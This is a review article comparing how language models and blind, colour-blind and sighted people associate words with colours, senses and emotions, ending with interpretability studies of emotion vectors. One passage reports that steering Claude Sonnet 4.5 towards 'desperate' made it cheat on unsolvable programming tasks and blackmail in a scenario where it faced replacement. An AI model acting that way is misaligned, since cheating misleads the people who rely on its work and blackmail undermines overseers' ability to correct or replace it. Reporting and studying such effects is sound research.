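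Another explanation, closer to Locke's, is that blind people know shapes by touch, so a description of a shape can call up something they have felt, while "white" has nothing similar to call up. Kim and colleagues can't rule this out. Blind people may also have less use for the facts about colour they do learn. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an older experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups.

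In 2021 Kim, Aheimer, Montané Manrara and Bedny tested how 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people reason about the colours of objects (Barratt 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). Both groups judged that two strawberries or two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars. The researchers also described objects the participants had never come across, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand and a yellow triangular gadget the size of a thumb (The Brighter Side, *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way*), and asked whether another such object would have the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave the same answers. They could not have memorised these answers, so they must have reasoned from the difference between natural and manufactured things.

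The brain may also store colour differently in people who have never seen it. Using brain scans, Alfonso Caramazza and colleagues found that "red" and "justice" involved the same brain areas in people born blind (Harvard, 2019). Caramazza, an early critic of grounded cognition, thinks that these areas hold information that comes through language. If so, "red" is an abstract concept for people born blind, though they can use it well. He added that the evidence was far from definitive.

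### A blind person and a model on the same task

Hauptman and colleagues tested whether a learner without any senses could make similar inferences. They asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a version of GPT-4 how many colours an object was likely to have. The objects came in pairs, 30 in all, that were similar in shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helps one object do its job but is irrelevant or distracting for the other. Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text. Xu and colleagues' account of GPT-4 contradicts that, but the model received only text in the experiment.

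Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. An individual blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a reference group of 40 sighted people, compared with 0.72 for another sighted person. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted individuals. The researchers also compared the size of the difference within each pair, such as how many more colours a fairy tale book has than a manual. On this measure, GPT-4's correlation was 0.60 with blind people and 0.23 with sighted people, though the lower figure could be due to chance. The correlation between blind and sighted people was 0.51. With only 30 pairs these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that blind people and the model drew on some of the same information in language.

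The explanations that participants and GPT-4 gave show why explanations should not be taken at face value. A blind participant said that a manual needs a single colour to be easy to find among other booklets. GPT-4 had never seen a manual, but it began its answer as a sighted person might, with "Most I've seen usually have a base color".

Models can also do better than blind people on simple facts. Hauptman and colleagues note that in one study only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted participants did. GPT-4 correctly gives brown as the colour of aardvarks and pink as the colour of axolotls. (Smaller models sometimes give green for bananas, perhaps because people mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual.) A blind person may hear the colour of a polar bear a few times in their life, but a model has processed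 a large share of everything people have written about polar bears. Text does contain this information, so the poor agreement on animal colours shows a limit on what people learn from the language they hear.

### The structure of colour in text

A model could give the right colour for each object without learning how colours relate. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of whether models learn these relations. They used BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, language models trained on text to fill in missing words or spot replaced ones. They compared the models' vectors for 18 common colour words with the positions of those colours in CIELAB, a standard system that gives each colour three numbers, for lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow. The distance between two colours in CIELAB corresponds to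 how different they look.

Abdou and colleagues turned each distance *d* into a similarity with the formula

similarity = e^(−0.001 × d²)

Two colours 10 units apart then have a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.41 at 30 units and 0.03 at 60. The formula reflects the idea that beyond a certain distance, moving colours further apart doesn't make them look any more different. Abdou and colleagues then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to check whether pairs of colours that look alike also have similar vectors.

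BERT's best score was 0.24, with the colour words in simple sentences such as "the skirt is red". This means that the model and human vision agree about 62% of the time on which of two pairs of colours is more alike, where guessing would give 50%. The match is weak but real, since shuffling the colours removed it. Counts of neighbouring words, scored by pointwise mutual information (PMI), reached between 0.11 and 0.17, and static word vectors reached 0.23, so simpler methods could already capture most of what BERT did. Larger versions of BERT did better than smaller ones, which suggested that the match would improve as models grew.

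Abdou and colleagues report much higher scores from a second test, in which they predicted the three CIELAB numbers for each of 330 colour samples from the vectors of the names people gave it. Even the PMI counts scored at least 0.70 out of 1. But the names alone indicate roughly what colour a sample is, so even random vectors, one for each name, might have scored well. The RSA result is better evidence about what the vectors contain.

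Abdou and colleagues also found that the match was worse for words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death". These phrases contain little information about how red or black looks. GPT-4 did much better on a related task, in which Marjieh and colleagues asked it how similar two colours are.

### Colours for words that have none

People also connect colours with things that have no colour, such as numbers and feelings. Some of these links are conventions, such as "green with envy", that a model can learn from text. In *Statistical or embodied?* (2025), Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues tested words without such conventions. According to Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025), they recruited more than 500 men with normal colour vision and over 150 colour-blind men. They chose men because colour blindness is more common in men and using only men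 avoided possible sex differences. They also asked GPT-3.5, a text-only model, each question more than 100 times.

Participants chose which of twelve colours best and least matched each term. The terms included emotions such as shame, school and university subjects such as "math" and "sociology", the numbers one to five, and made-up words such as "ambous", "smeex" and "gricker". For any given term, between 20% and 40% of people in each group picked the same colour. This is more agreement than chance would produce. If 150 people chose at random, each colour would get about 8% of the choices on average, and the most popular would get about 12%.

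| Question | Most common choice among people | Most common choice from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of "math" | blue | blue, more strongly than people |
| Colour of "gricker" | grey | green, overwhelmingly |
| Opposite colour for "math" | pink | purple |

GPT-3.5's answers were as repeatable as people's but often differed from them. Colour-blind men and men with normal vision agreed with each other more than either group agreed with the model. In an AIhub interview, *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault argues that colour-blind people do not learn about colour from word statistics alone, because if they did, their answers should be closer to the model's. He says they can also draw on their emotions, on sounds and on the colours or shades they do see. He compares this with an experiment in which most people match the made-up word "Kiki" with a spiky shape and "Bobo" with a round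 one, without being taught to.

This is a plausible account of how people find a colour for "gricker", but the experiment doesn't separate it from other explanations. Most colour-blind men see many colours, so the two human groups may have answered similarly because of shared sight as well as shared language. GPT-3.5 overwhelmingly chose "green" for "gricker", while people spread their choices. Part of the distance between them may therefore reflect the lack of variety that models also show in free association, rather than a different association between word and colour. "Green" is also an understandable answer, since "green" and "grey" both share their first two letters with "gricker". Perhaps the model and the people used a similar cue but chose different colours.

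The tasks involving opposites are harder to explain away, because Nadler and colleagues report that the model often failed to give coherent answers when asked to invert its own associations. A mismatch with people would prove little by itself, since pink is not obviously a better opposite for "math" than purple. USC Chan, the University of Southern California division where one of the researchers works, mentions "the opposite of green" as a case where ChatGPT failed more often than people. ChatGPT also had more trouble with new metaphors such as "the meeting made him burgundy". A person hearing this phrase for the first time can think of a face changing colour and guess that the man was angry or embarrassed. Text contains the facts needed for the same guess, since writers often describe people going red with anger, but the model has to combine those facts to reach an answer that nobody has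 written down.

Nadler and colleagues also asked everyone, this time including professional painters, to explain their choices. People referred to what they had seen or felt more often than ChatGPT did, and painters did so most often. The painters' answers are good evidence that working with colour changes how people think about it. The model's answers are weaker evidence, because Xu and colleagues found that OpenAI's models tended to reply that they had no body, and such a model will seldom explain a choice by something it has felt. However, in Hauptman and colleagues' study, GPT-4 wrote of manuals it had "seen", which suggests that a model's wording can also imply experience. In *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*, their summary for the Cognitive Science Society, Nadler and colleagues cautiously write that associations in language may explain much of what people make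 of colour words, and that hands-on experience adds to it.

### Which differences may come from the model's age

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, is several generations old. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) tested its successor, GPT-4, on a finer scale. Students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had rated how strongly they associated each of 71 colours with each of 70 concepts, ranging from "carrot" and "sky" to "justice", "driving" and "beside". GPT-4 rated the same combinations, with each colour given as a hex code, the six-character code that specifies a colour on a web page (white is #FFFFFF).

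GPT-4's ratings had an average correlation of 0.71 with people's, or 0.73 when the researchers averaged ten ratings, against a human ceiling of 0.93. A version that could process images reached 0.76 when it received only a patch of the colour, which was not a reliable improvement, and 0.80 when it received both the patch and the code. Mukherjee and colleagues explain the success of the codes by the fact that the code that draws a picture on a web page contains its exact colours, and the same page often has text about what the picture shows. A model that processes only text can therefore still learn which colours go with which subjects, whereas blind people do not get this information about colour from conversation.

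How well GPT-4 matched people's colour associations depended on whether a few colours stand out for a concept, not on whether the concept is abstract. People associate "love" strongly with a few colours, and GPT-4 matched them well. It matched people poorly on "bird", which is concrete but has no typical colour. People also agreed less with one another about concepts like "bird". The model's mistakes therefore fall where convention is weakest, rather than on visible things in general, where sight ought to matter most.

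The model's associations were also useful for choosing chart colours. The researchers used ratings from the version that processed images to colour bar charts, then asked people to match four concepts to four bars without a key. People got 81% right, against 66% for an earlier group who saw colours chosen from human ratings. The earlier group did the task online during the pandemic, when participants may have paid less attention, so the comparison doesn't show that the model's ratings are better than people's.

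Training on images seems to have helped in a more controlled comparison than those in the earlier research on sensory ratings. Of two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, similar in size and design, the one that accepts images had a correlation with people of 0.50, and the one that accepts only text had a correlation below 0.40. But the first version also received images of the colours during the test, so its advantage may come partly from the form of the question. Both correlations were well below that of GPT-4, which is older but much larger, so a model's size matters as well as its age.

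Part of the gap that Nadler and colleagues found on words such as "math" may therefore be specific to GPT-3.5. The comparison isn't exact, because choosing one colour out of twelve differs from rating 71 colours, and the students who rated the colours had normal vision. GPT-3.5's trouble with opposites and new metaphors may also be due to its age, since both require combining several known facts, which later models do far better. But Mukherjee and colleagues tested neither opposites nor made-up words, so their results can't show whether these gaps have closed.

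There is less reason to expect a newer model to agree with people about "gricker". People have written a great deal about how colours relate to one another and which colours go with anger, carrots and love, so blind people, colour-blind people and text-only models can learn much of this from language. Nobody had written about the colour of "gricker", so people and models had to make a new association, and people could draw on sounds and sensations as well as words. Text may still help, since word vectors can predict some of what people associate with made-up words. A fair retest would need new made-up words, because press coverage of the study has put the human answer for "gricker" on the web, where a newer model could have learned it.

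## Emotional and abstract concepts

People born blind have to learn about colour from others, but they feel fear and joy themselves. A language model has only what people have written about colour or emotions. If missing experience makes a model's associations unlike people's, the difference should show in words for emotions and in abstract words such as "justice", which people may understand partly through their feelings.

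Ratings show little sign of such a difference. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, asked GPT-4o to rate a standard set of English words on the same scales people had used. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for valence (pleasantness), 0.79 for arousal (excitement), and 0.89 to 0.93 for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Across five models and several sets of words and pictures, agreement was weakest for arousal, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.81.

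Models also agree with one another about valence. In the ratings that Kriegmair and Wulff collected from ten models, disagreements over particular words made up only 4.8% of the variation for valence, compared with 22.6% for arousal. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) reports that models match the Glasgow norms better on valence and arousal than on dominance (feeling in control). However, *Effects of Emotional Experience in Lexical Decision* argues that one or two dimensions are very unlikely to capture everything people learn from having emotions.

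When a question doesn't mention feelings, they come up much less often in models' answers than in people's. A model may rate "grief" as unpleasant, just as people do, and still leave feelings out when it lists associations for an abstract word.

### Answers to pleasant and unpleasant words

Vintar and Javoršek used forty Slovene cues, the twenty most pleasant and twenty most unpleasant words that were also cues in the Slovene branch of the Small World of Words. That branch contains over 60,000 answers from 1,396 people. The pleasant cues included "freedom" and "mom", and the unpleasant ones included "death" and "betray". Vintar and Javoršek prompted three models for associations with each cue and took three answers for each. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 and GaMS-9B, a smaller model with extra training in Slovene.

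They then looked up the valence of each answer in a Slovene emotion lexicon, where 0 is extremely unpleasant, 0.5 is neutral and 1 is extremely pleasant.

| Respondent | Overlap with people's answers | Average valence, pleasant cues | Average valence, unpleasant cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Claude | 23% | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Llama | 18% | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| GaMS | 14% | 0.71 | 0.25 |

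Vintar and Javoršek note that the overlap between people typically doesn't exceed 40%, so the percentages here are not as low as they look. Each model gave only 120 answers, so the percentages correspond to 28, 22 and 17 shared answers, and Claude's lead over GaMS is eleven words.

All three models gave more unpleasant answers to the unpleasant cues than people did. The pattern is less clear for the pleasant cues, where GaMS was slightly less positive than people. Vintar and Javoršek suggest that the models almost never answer with an opposite, whereas people often do. An opposite usually has the reverse valence, so answering "death" with "life" pulls the average towards the middle.

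They did not count the opposites, but it is possible to estimate how many would explain the difference. Suppose that the opposites of unpleasant words have an average valence of 0.75, and that people's other answers average 0.29, like Claude's and Llama's. People would then have to answer with an opposite about 17% of the time to reach an average of 0.37. That is a lot, and neutral answers could account for some of the difference. For "dangerous", people answer "man" and "dog", which are not unpleasant words in themselves, while the models answer "risky" and "hazardous", which are.

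People also gave surprising answers more often than the models did. The paper takes its title from someone who answered "truth" (*resnica*) with "no diaper" (*ni plenica*), which rhymes in Slovene. Someone else answered "shot" with "Sarajevo", probably thinking of the siege, and another answered "winner" with the title of an Abba song. But rhymes and song titles come from language and culture, so these answers are weak evidence that people's associations differ from the models' because people have bodies.

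An answer's valence also doesn't show whether it names a feeling. "Attack" and "injury" would be very unpleasant answers to "violence", but neither names a feeling, as "fear" does. A model could therefore give more unpleasant answers than people while mentioning fewer feelings. Researchers have to sort the answers by kind to check whether this happens.

### What people and models list for abstract words

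Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018), in *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*, asked sixty German speakers at Ulm University to respond to fifty abstract nouns each, writing down about four properties, situations or associations per noun as spontaneously as possible. The study covered 296 nouns in all, with ten people answering for each. Two trained coders sorted the answers by type.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Odysseas Chlapanis, Orfeas Menis Mastromichalakis and Christos Papadimitriou gave English versions of 293 of these nouns to 21 models from five companies. Each model listed four properties of each noun ten times, so every noun had as many lists from each model as from people. The table gives the average share of each kind of answer for people and for three leading models of early 2026, with examples for "sympathy".

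| Kind of answer | Example | People | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | hug | 33.7% | 31.1% | 30.4% | 35.2% |
| Internal state or emotion | joy | 32.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 7.6% |
| Social | friends | 7.8% | 10.5% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| Verbal association | sun | 26.0% | 44.7% | 48.1% | 47.9% |

The models mentioned things one can see, hear or do about as often as people did. The answers they left out were mostly about internal states, and they gave verbal associations instead. If a lack of senses were the whole explanation, one would expect the models to have given fewer sensorimotor answers too.

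Harpaintner and colleagues used "internal state" for feelings, motivation, will and other mental processes, and also for answers that describe someone's character or evaluate the concept. They counted bodily sensations, such as a stomach ache for "hunger", as sensorimotor. So the shortfall is in how often models mention what goes on in people's minds, which includes more than emotions.

Matching the overall shares would not be enough to match people, because a model might mention feelings for the wrong words. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore looked at each kind of answer separately. For internal states, for example, they listed the share of such answers that people gave for each noun, made the same list for a model, and correlated the two lists. They then averaged the four correlations. For GPT-5.4, this gives

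mean r = (0.332 + 0.258 + 0.400 + 0.213) / 4 = 0.30

The four numbers are for sensorimotor, internal-state, social and verbal answers, in that order. The best model, a version of Llama 3.1, scored only 0.38, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Of Google's three Gemma models, the largest scored 0.20 and the smallest 0.27. The models' answers were also closer to one another than to people's answers. Pooling the answers of all 21 models raised the score only to 0.39.

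The ceiling of 0.97 is probably too high. Chlapanis and colleagues had to estimate it from published averages because Harpaintner and colleagues had not released individual answers. By the general Spearman–Brown formula, a group of ten people can reach 0.97 only if one person's shares for a word correlate with another's at about 0.79, which seems unlikely when each person gives only four answers per word. But even if the true ceiling were 0.8, the best model would reach less than half of it.

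Chlapanis and colleagues repeated the test with a different set of norms, from *Conceptual structure of emotions* (Kelly, Kenett and colleagues, 2024), which collected features of emotion words, other abstract words and concrete words from native English speakers. The task was a guessing game in which participants gave clues to help a partner work out the word. The instructions ruled out synonyms and associations that merely come to mind, such as "cat" for "dog". On the 235 abstract words, the best of the 21 models scored 0.37. The human ceiling, which Chlapanis and colleagues could compute directly from individual people's answers, was 0.92.

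The two experiments agree, so it is unlikely that the German speakers or the translation caused the gap. The ranking of the models was less stable. The Llama model that came first with the German norms scored only 0.24 with the English ones.

On concrete words, such as names of objects, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53 against the same ceiling of 0.92. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, but 0.53 is still far below 0.92, so the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the gap is larger for abstract concepts.

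### How well the result holds up

People may list a word's obvious features before feelings, or the reverse, so a limit of four answers could affect the results. Chlapanis and colleagues asked the three leading models for eight and then twelve properties. With twelve, verbal associations fell to 35–39% of answers, replaced mostly by sensorimotor and social ones. Internal states never exceeded 17%, about half the human share.

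They also tried different wording. In one version, the model had to recall moments when it had personally experienced the word. This made all three models' associations less like people's, perhaps because the models had no such moments to recall. In another version, the model had to write the first things an ordinary person would associate with the word, without trying to be complete or accurate. Claude's score rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and Gemini's from 0.26 to 0.30, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. The models' attempts to give good answers may therefore explain some of the gap, but not much of it.

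The training that turns a base model into a chatbot could also discourage talk of feelings. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Chlapanis and colleagues gave each one three worked examples and let it continue the pattern. They gave the instruction-tuned versions the same text.

| Model | Mean correlation with people | Internal states | Verbal associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.41 | 23.9% | 42.1% |
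| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 0.37 | 17.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 0.45 | 22.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.36 | 17.6% | 44.0% |

Both base models were closer to people and mentioned internal states more often, but they gave at least as many verbal associations. The worked examples complicate the comparison because they affect the answers. When Chlapanis and colleagues chose examples that favoured one kind of answer, the base models shifted towards it by six to eight percentage points and the instruction-tuned models by three or four. They could not run the test on the leading models because the base versions are not public.

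Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models have counterparts that were also trained on images, and in both pairs the counterpart matched people slightly less closely. The models in each pair may differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of images in general.

The sorting of the answers is the most doubtful part of the method. Chlapanis and colleagues used another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to do it. To check the model's labels, two of them sorted 2,077 answers by hand, and they agreed with each other on only 69%. The model agreed with the human labels on 67%. Replacing its labels with human ones changed the shares by at most about two percentage points, and the scores by even less.

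This shows that a language model and the researchers sort the models' answers in much the same way, but not that they would have sorted the German speakers' answers as the coders in Ulm did. If the Ulm coders were more willing to count an answer as an internal state, part of the gap in that experiment would come from the coding. Coding differences are less of a concern with the English norms. Kelly and colleagues had published nearly 50,000 answers with their labels, and the model that sorted answers for that experiment agreed with those labels 69% of the time, more often than two human coders agreed with each other (64%).

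The companies have since released newer models, which might do better, but the results don't suggest a trend in that direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older and cheaper model, scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro in both experiments.

### Rating a dimension and bringing it to mind

Chlapanis and colleagues also had the 21 models rate 751 English nouns for which human ratings already existed. For each noun, the models rated their agreement with 14 statements, such as "I relate this word with human emotion", from 1 to 7. The statements covered subjects including colour, morality, social life and time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against a ceiling of 0.87.

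Model size mattered much more for the senses than for emotion and thought. The smallest Gemma model's ratings for the senses were unrelated to people's (−0.09), while the largest model scored 0.70. On the scales for emotion, morality and other inner matters, the same two models scored 0.59 and 0.78, so even a small model can predict fairly well which nouns people connect with emotion. Many of the large models still matched people poorly on movement, as in Xu and colleagues' study.

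The rating task used different words, including concrete ones, so Chlapanis and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 93 nouns that appear in both tasks. They kept only the three kinds of content that both tasks cover, which left out verbal associations. Averaged over the 21 models, these are the results:

| Task | Correlation with people | Human ceiling | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
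| Rating | 0.58 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Listing properties | 0.31 | 0.97 | 32% |

If the ceiling for listing is closer to 0.8, the last figure would be about 39%, still half the figure for rating. Chance variation between runs can't explain the difference either, because results from repeated runs of a model were about as stable as the human averages.

A rating question specifies which dimension to consider. To rate how strongly "divorce" relates to emotion, a model needs only the information that divorces are upsetting. When it is asked what comes to mind for "divorce", it has to choose four things from everything it could say. People face the same choice. A divorce lawyer might well answer "custody, settlement, court, fees" and still give the word the highest possible rating for emotion. We would conclude only that other things come to mind first, not that the lawyer doesn't know how divorce feels.

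Property lists are therefore poor evidence of what a person or model doesn't know. *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* warns that people's lists are not a direct readout of a concept, since some parts of a meaning are hard to put into words. The lists record what a person or model produces first, which matters because speakers are rarely told which dimension to consider. For example, a model that would rate "redundancy" as very unpleasant might still answer a question about one with four legal points, when the person asking may also need to hear about the worry.

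Chlapanis and colleagues looked for the missing dimensions inside two Gemma models. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that break a model's internal vectors down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For most of the 14 dimensions, they found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. Some of this correlation may be due to chance, since they picked the best match from many candidates.

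They then tried *steering* the smaller Gemma model, which means changing its internal state directly and observing the effect on its output. They held one feature at a high value while the model listed properties. With a feature for emotional and motivational states, the share of internal-state answers rose by 9.4 percentage points. The model normally gives about 23%, so this would bring it close to people's 32.5%. But the answers still didn't resemble people's, because forcing a feature on doesn't make the model use it where people would. To match people, a model would have to mention feelings for "argument" and leave them out for "theory".

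### Emotions as directions inside a model

Other researchers have studied how models represent emotions without asking them to list anything. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, started from a collection of about 211,000 short texts that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They ran texts with a single label through Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models and recorded the internal vector at the end of each one. For each emotion, they then calculated

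emotion vector = average vector for texts with that emotion − average vector for neutral texts

If texts about anger averaged (3, 1) and neutral texts averaged (1, 2), the vector for anger would be (2, −1). Subtracting the neutral average removes what the two sets of texts have in common and leaves a direction that represents anger.

The 27 emotion vectors varied mostly along two directions that fit valence and arousal, and the emotions lay roughly in a circle along them. Joy was opposite sadness, with excitement and relief at different points between them. The psychologist James Russell had described a similar circle for human emotions in 1980. Sun and colleagues also projected 44,728 single words onto the two directions. The results correlated with people's ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. The researchers suggest that arousal depends on the situation, which a single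 word doesn't convey.

Steering a model along these directions changes the emotional tone of its replies. When Sun and colleagues added the valence direction to the models' internal vectors, replies to neutral prompts became more pleasant, and when they subtracted it, replies became more unpleasant. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which three people, who didn't know which way the model had been steered, all recognised the shift between joy and anger. The model stayed fluent when steered towards joy, but produced garbled swearing when steered towards anger.

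Steering along the same directions also changed how often the models refused requests or flattered the user. Sun and colleagues propose that an emotion vector could change what a model does simply by changing its choice of words, which they call *lexical mediation*. Refusals tend to contain words such as "sorry" and "can't", which have positions in the space of valence and arousal. Steering the model along these directions makes such words more or less probable, and a reply that begins with "sorry" tends to continue as a refusal.

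Researchers at Anthropic did the most detailed work of this kind on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write short stories in which characters experience each of 171 emotions, then derived one vector per emotion from the model's internal activity on the stories. These vectors had a roughly circular layout, like those in the smaller models.

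The vectors were active in passages where the emotion was relevant, whether or not the text named it. In one test, a user mentioned taking a painkiller, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Recognising the danger requires knowledge of medicine as well as of emotion words. The vectors tracked the emotion that mattered at that point in the text, which might belong to the user or to a character in a story, so they didn't represent a lasting mood of the model's own.

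Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model with these vectors. Vectors for pleasant emotions strengthened its preference for an activity. The vector for "desperate" made it cheat more often on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, and made it more likely to use blackmail in a test scenario where it was about to be replaced. The vector for "calm" made blackmail less likely. Some of the cheating came with composed reasoning that showed no sign of desperation. A shift towards emotional words alone does not easily explain this, though a subtler effect on word choice remains possible.

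They call these patterns *functional emotions*, meaning that an internal representation of an emotion leads the model to behave as a person might under that emotion's influence. They add that functional emotions may work quite differently from human ones and do not imply that the model has any subjective experience.

### From knowing the word to feeling the emotion

These experiments bear on four different things, which the question "does the model have emotions?" runs together.

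| | In the case of fear |
|---|---|
| Knowing an emotion word's use | saying when people call someone afraid, and rating "fear" as unpleasant |
| Representing the emotion | having an internal state that occurs when a situation is frightening, even if nobody says so |
| Being moved by the representation | behaving differently because of that state |
| Feeling | being consciously afraid |

Understanding a feeling, having it, and showing it in behavior can occur separately in people. Someone who has never been seasick can use the word "seasick" correctly. A reader can follow a character's terror closely without being frightened, and a frightened surgeon may operate exactly as usual.

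Models have clearly learned how people use emotion words. The ratings are good evidence of this, as is the nearly equal performance of small and large models. Several groups also found similar structure in models from different companies, which is strong evidence that models represent emotions. The painkiller test is especially useful because it contained no emotion words, so detecting such words cannot explain the result.

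It is less clear whether these representations normally influence what models do. Steering can change a model's behaviour by making an emotion vector unusually strong, but the same vector might do little at its ordinary strength. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that altering emotion features in a small Qwen model affected its reasoning, its safety and its behaviour over several steps, but the effects did not simply grow as the change got stronger.

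Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tested the effect of emotion in a setting closer to ordinary use. They had small open models write a brief scene that would evoke an emotion without naming it, and left the scene in the conversation while the models played a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task. The player draws repeatedly from four decks. Two pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run because of heavy penalties, and the other two pay $50 a draw and make money overall. An earlier study had found that people in a happy mood learn to choose the better decks sooner than people in a sad one.

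The models learned too, but on average the emotional scene made no significant difference to their choices. Anger had an effect in some set-ups. In one, it made a Qwen model settle on a single deck about eleven rounds earlier but made OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b settle later. A model can apparently represent the anger in a scene it has written and still play much as before. However, these models were much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an imagined scene is a much weaker intervention than steering.

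None of these experiments measures feeling. Many psychologists distinguish an emotion, which can affect someone's behaviour without their noticing it, from a feeling, which is conscious, so a model could have something that works like an emotion and feel nothing. The shortage of feelings in models' property lists doesn't show that models have none. Holding one feature at a high value raised the share of internal-state answers in a small model's lists by nine percentage points, but it is very unlikely to have given the model feelings.

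A model's own reports are no better as evidence. Ho and colleagues asked the models to rate their own valence and arousal after writing a scene, and the ratings for each emotion fell in roughly the right place. But a model that had just written an infuriating or sad scene only had to understand the scene to give the right ratings. The procedure was also partly meant to prevent replies such as "I do not have emotions", which models otherwise tend to give. Models learn mostly from text written by people, who do have feelings, and developers then train the models in how to talk about themselves. A model might therefore say that it is angry, or that it feels nothing, regardless of which is true.

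## Why the associations differ

Besides missing experience, several things could make language models associate words differently from people. Writers leave out what their readers already know, and some sensations are hard to describe. Developers train chatbots to talk in a certain way, and researchers may be comparing people and models unfairly. Several of these causes could act together, so the most useful evidence is a result that one cause predicts and another does not.

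### What people leave unsaid

Gordon and Van Durme pointed out in 2013 that people rarely write down common facts and prefer to report unusual ones, which is known as *reporting bias*. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) note in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", because breathing is too obvious to mention. A model that only copied these frequencies would misrepresent how common everyday events are.

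Bananas became the standard example. "Green banana" appears much more often than "yellow banana" in Google Books. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Cory Paik and colleagues tested the small language models of the time on the colours of objects. The models' answers matched the text more closely than they matched people's perception, and they were worst for objects with only one typical colour. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues had one of these models, RoBERTa, fill in the missing colour in a sentence about most bananas, and its top choice was green.

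Paik and colleagues thought that nobody could remove reporting bias from all the text that a modern model needs. If models simply reproduced that bias, larger models should keep making the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested this with Paik's set of 521 objects. The table gives results for the 198 that have one typical colour, such as carrots and spinach. The first row shows the result of choosing the colour word that most often precedes the object's name in Google Books. The other rows show results for three sizes of Google's PaLM, measured in parameters (the adjustable connections in the network). Each model saw five worked examples first.

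| Source of the answer | Correct colour | Correlation with people | Correlation with Google Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | 44% | 0.44 | 1 |
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 53% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 73% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 81% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

As PaLM grew, its answers moved towards people's and slightly away from the counts. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 82%. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of the largest PaLM's errors and judged only one, red picnic baskets, to be a clear mistake. They suggest that large models may remember longer passages that give an object's typical colour, or may have learned what a word like "most" implies. Without the worked examples, the largest PaLM got only 53% right.

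GPT-4 gives the right colours even for aardvarks and axolotls, so reporting bias no longer explains much about colour. It may still matter for movement, which people seldom describe in writing, as Xu and colleagues suggested. Lee and colleagues tested whether models do worse on rare words, as they should if a shortage of text causes their errors. GPT-4's sensory ratings were at least as close to people's on rare words as on common ones, and the effect in the other three models was tiny. But the test is weak, because people seldom describe what a body does when it sits, even though "sit" is a common word.

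Reporting bias also fails to explain why models answered the Slovene word for "dangerous" with "risky", since "dangerous dog" is an ordinary phrase.

### What people struggle to describe

People can easily write that bananas are yellow when they have a reason to. It is much harder to describe how balancing on ice feels, or how the effort of lifting a full bucket differs from that of pushing a car. If language has too few words for such experiences, even the largest text-only model should do badly on them, and worst on the sensations that are hardest to describe.

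Smell and taste are the obvious candidates. Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025), in *The Zero Body Problem*, measured how much sensory language people use in short stories posted on the website Reddit. They looked up each word's eleven ratings in the Lancaster norms, plus a rating for concreteness, and gave more weight to words that occur in fewer stories:

score = sum of (rating × weight) / number of words that have ratings

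The weights run from 0 to 1. The human stories averaged 0.68 for sight and 0.41 for hearing, but 0.12 for smell and 0.10 for taste. This may be because smells and tastes are hard to put into words, or only because most events in a story involve neither.

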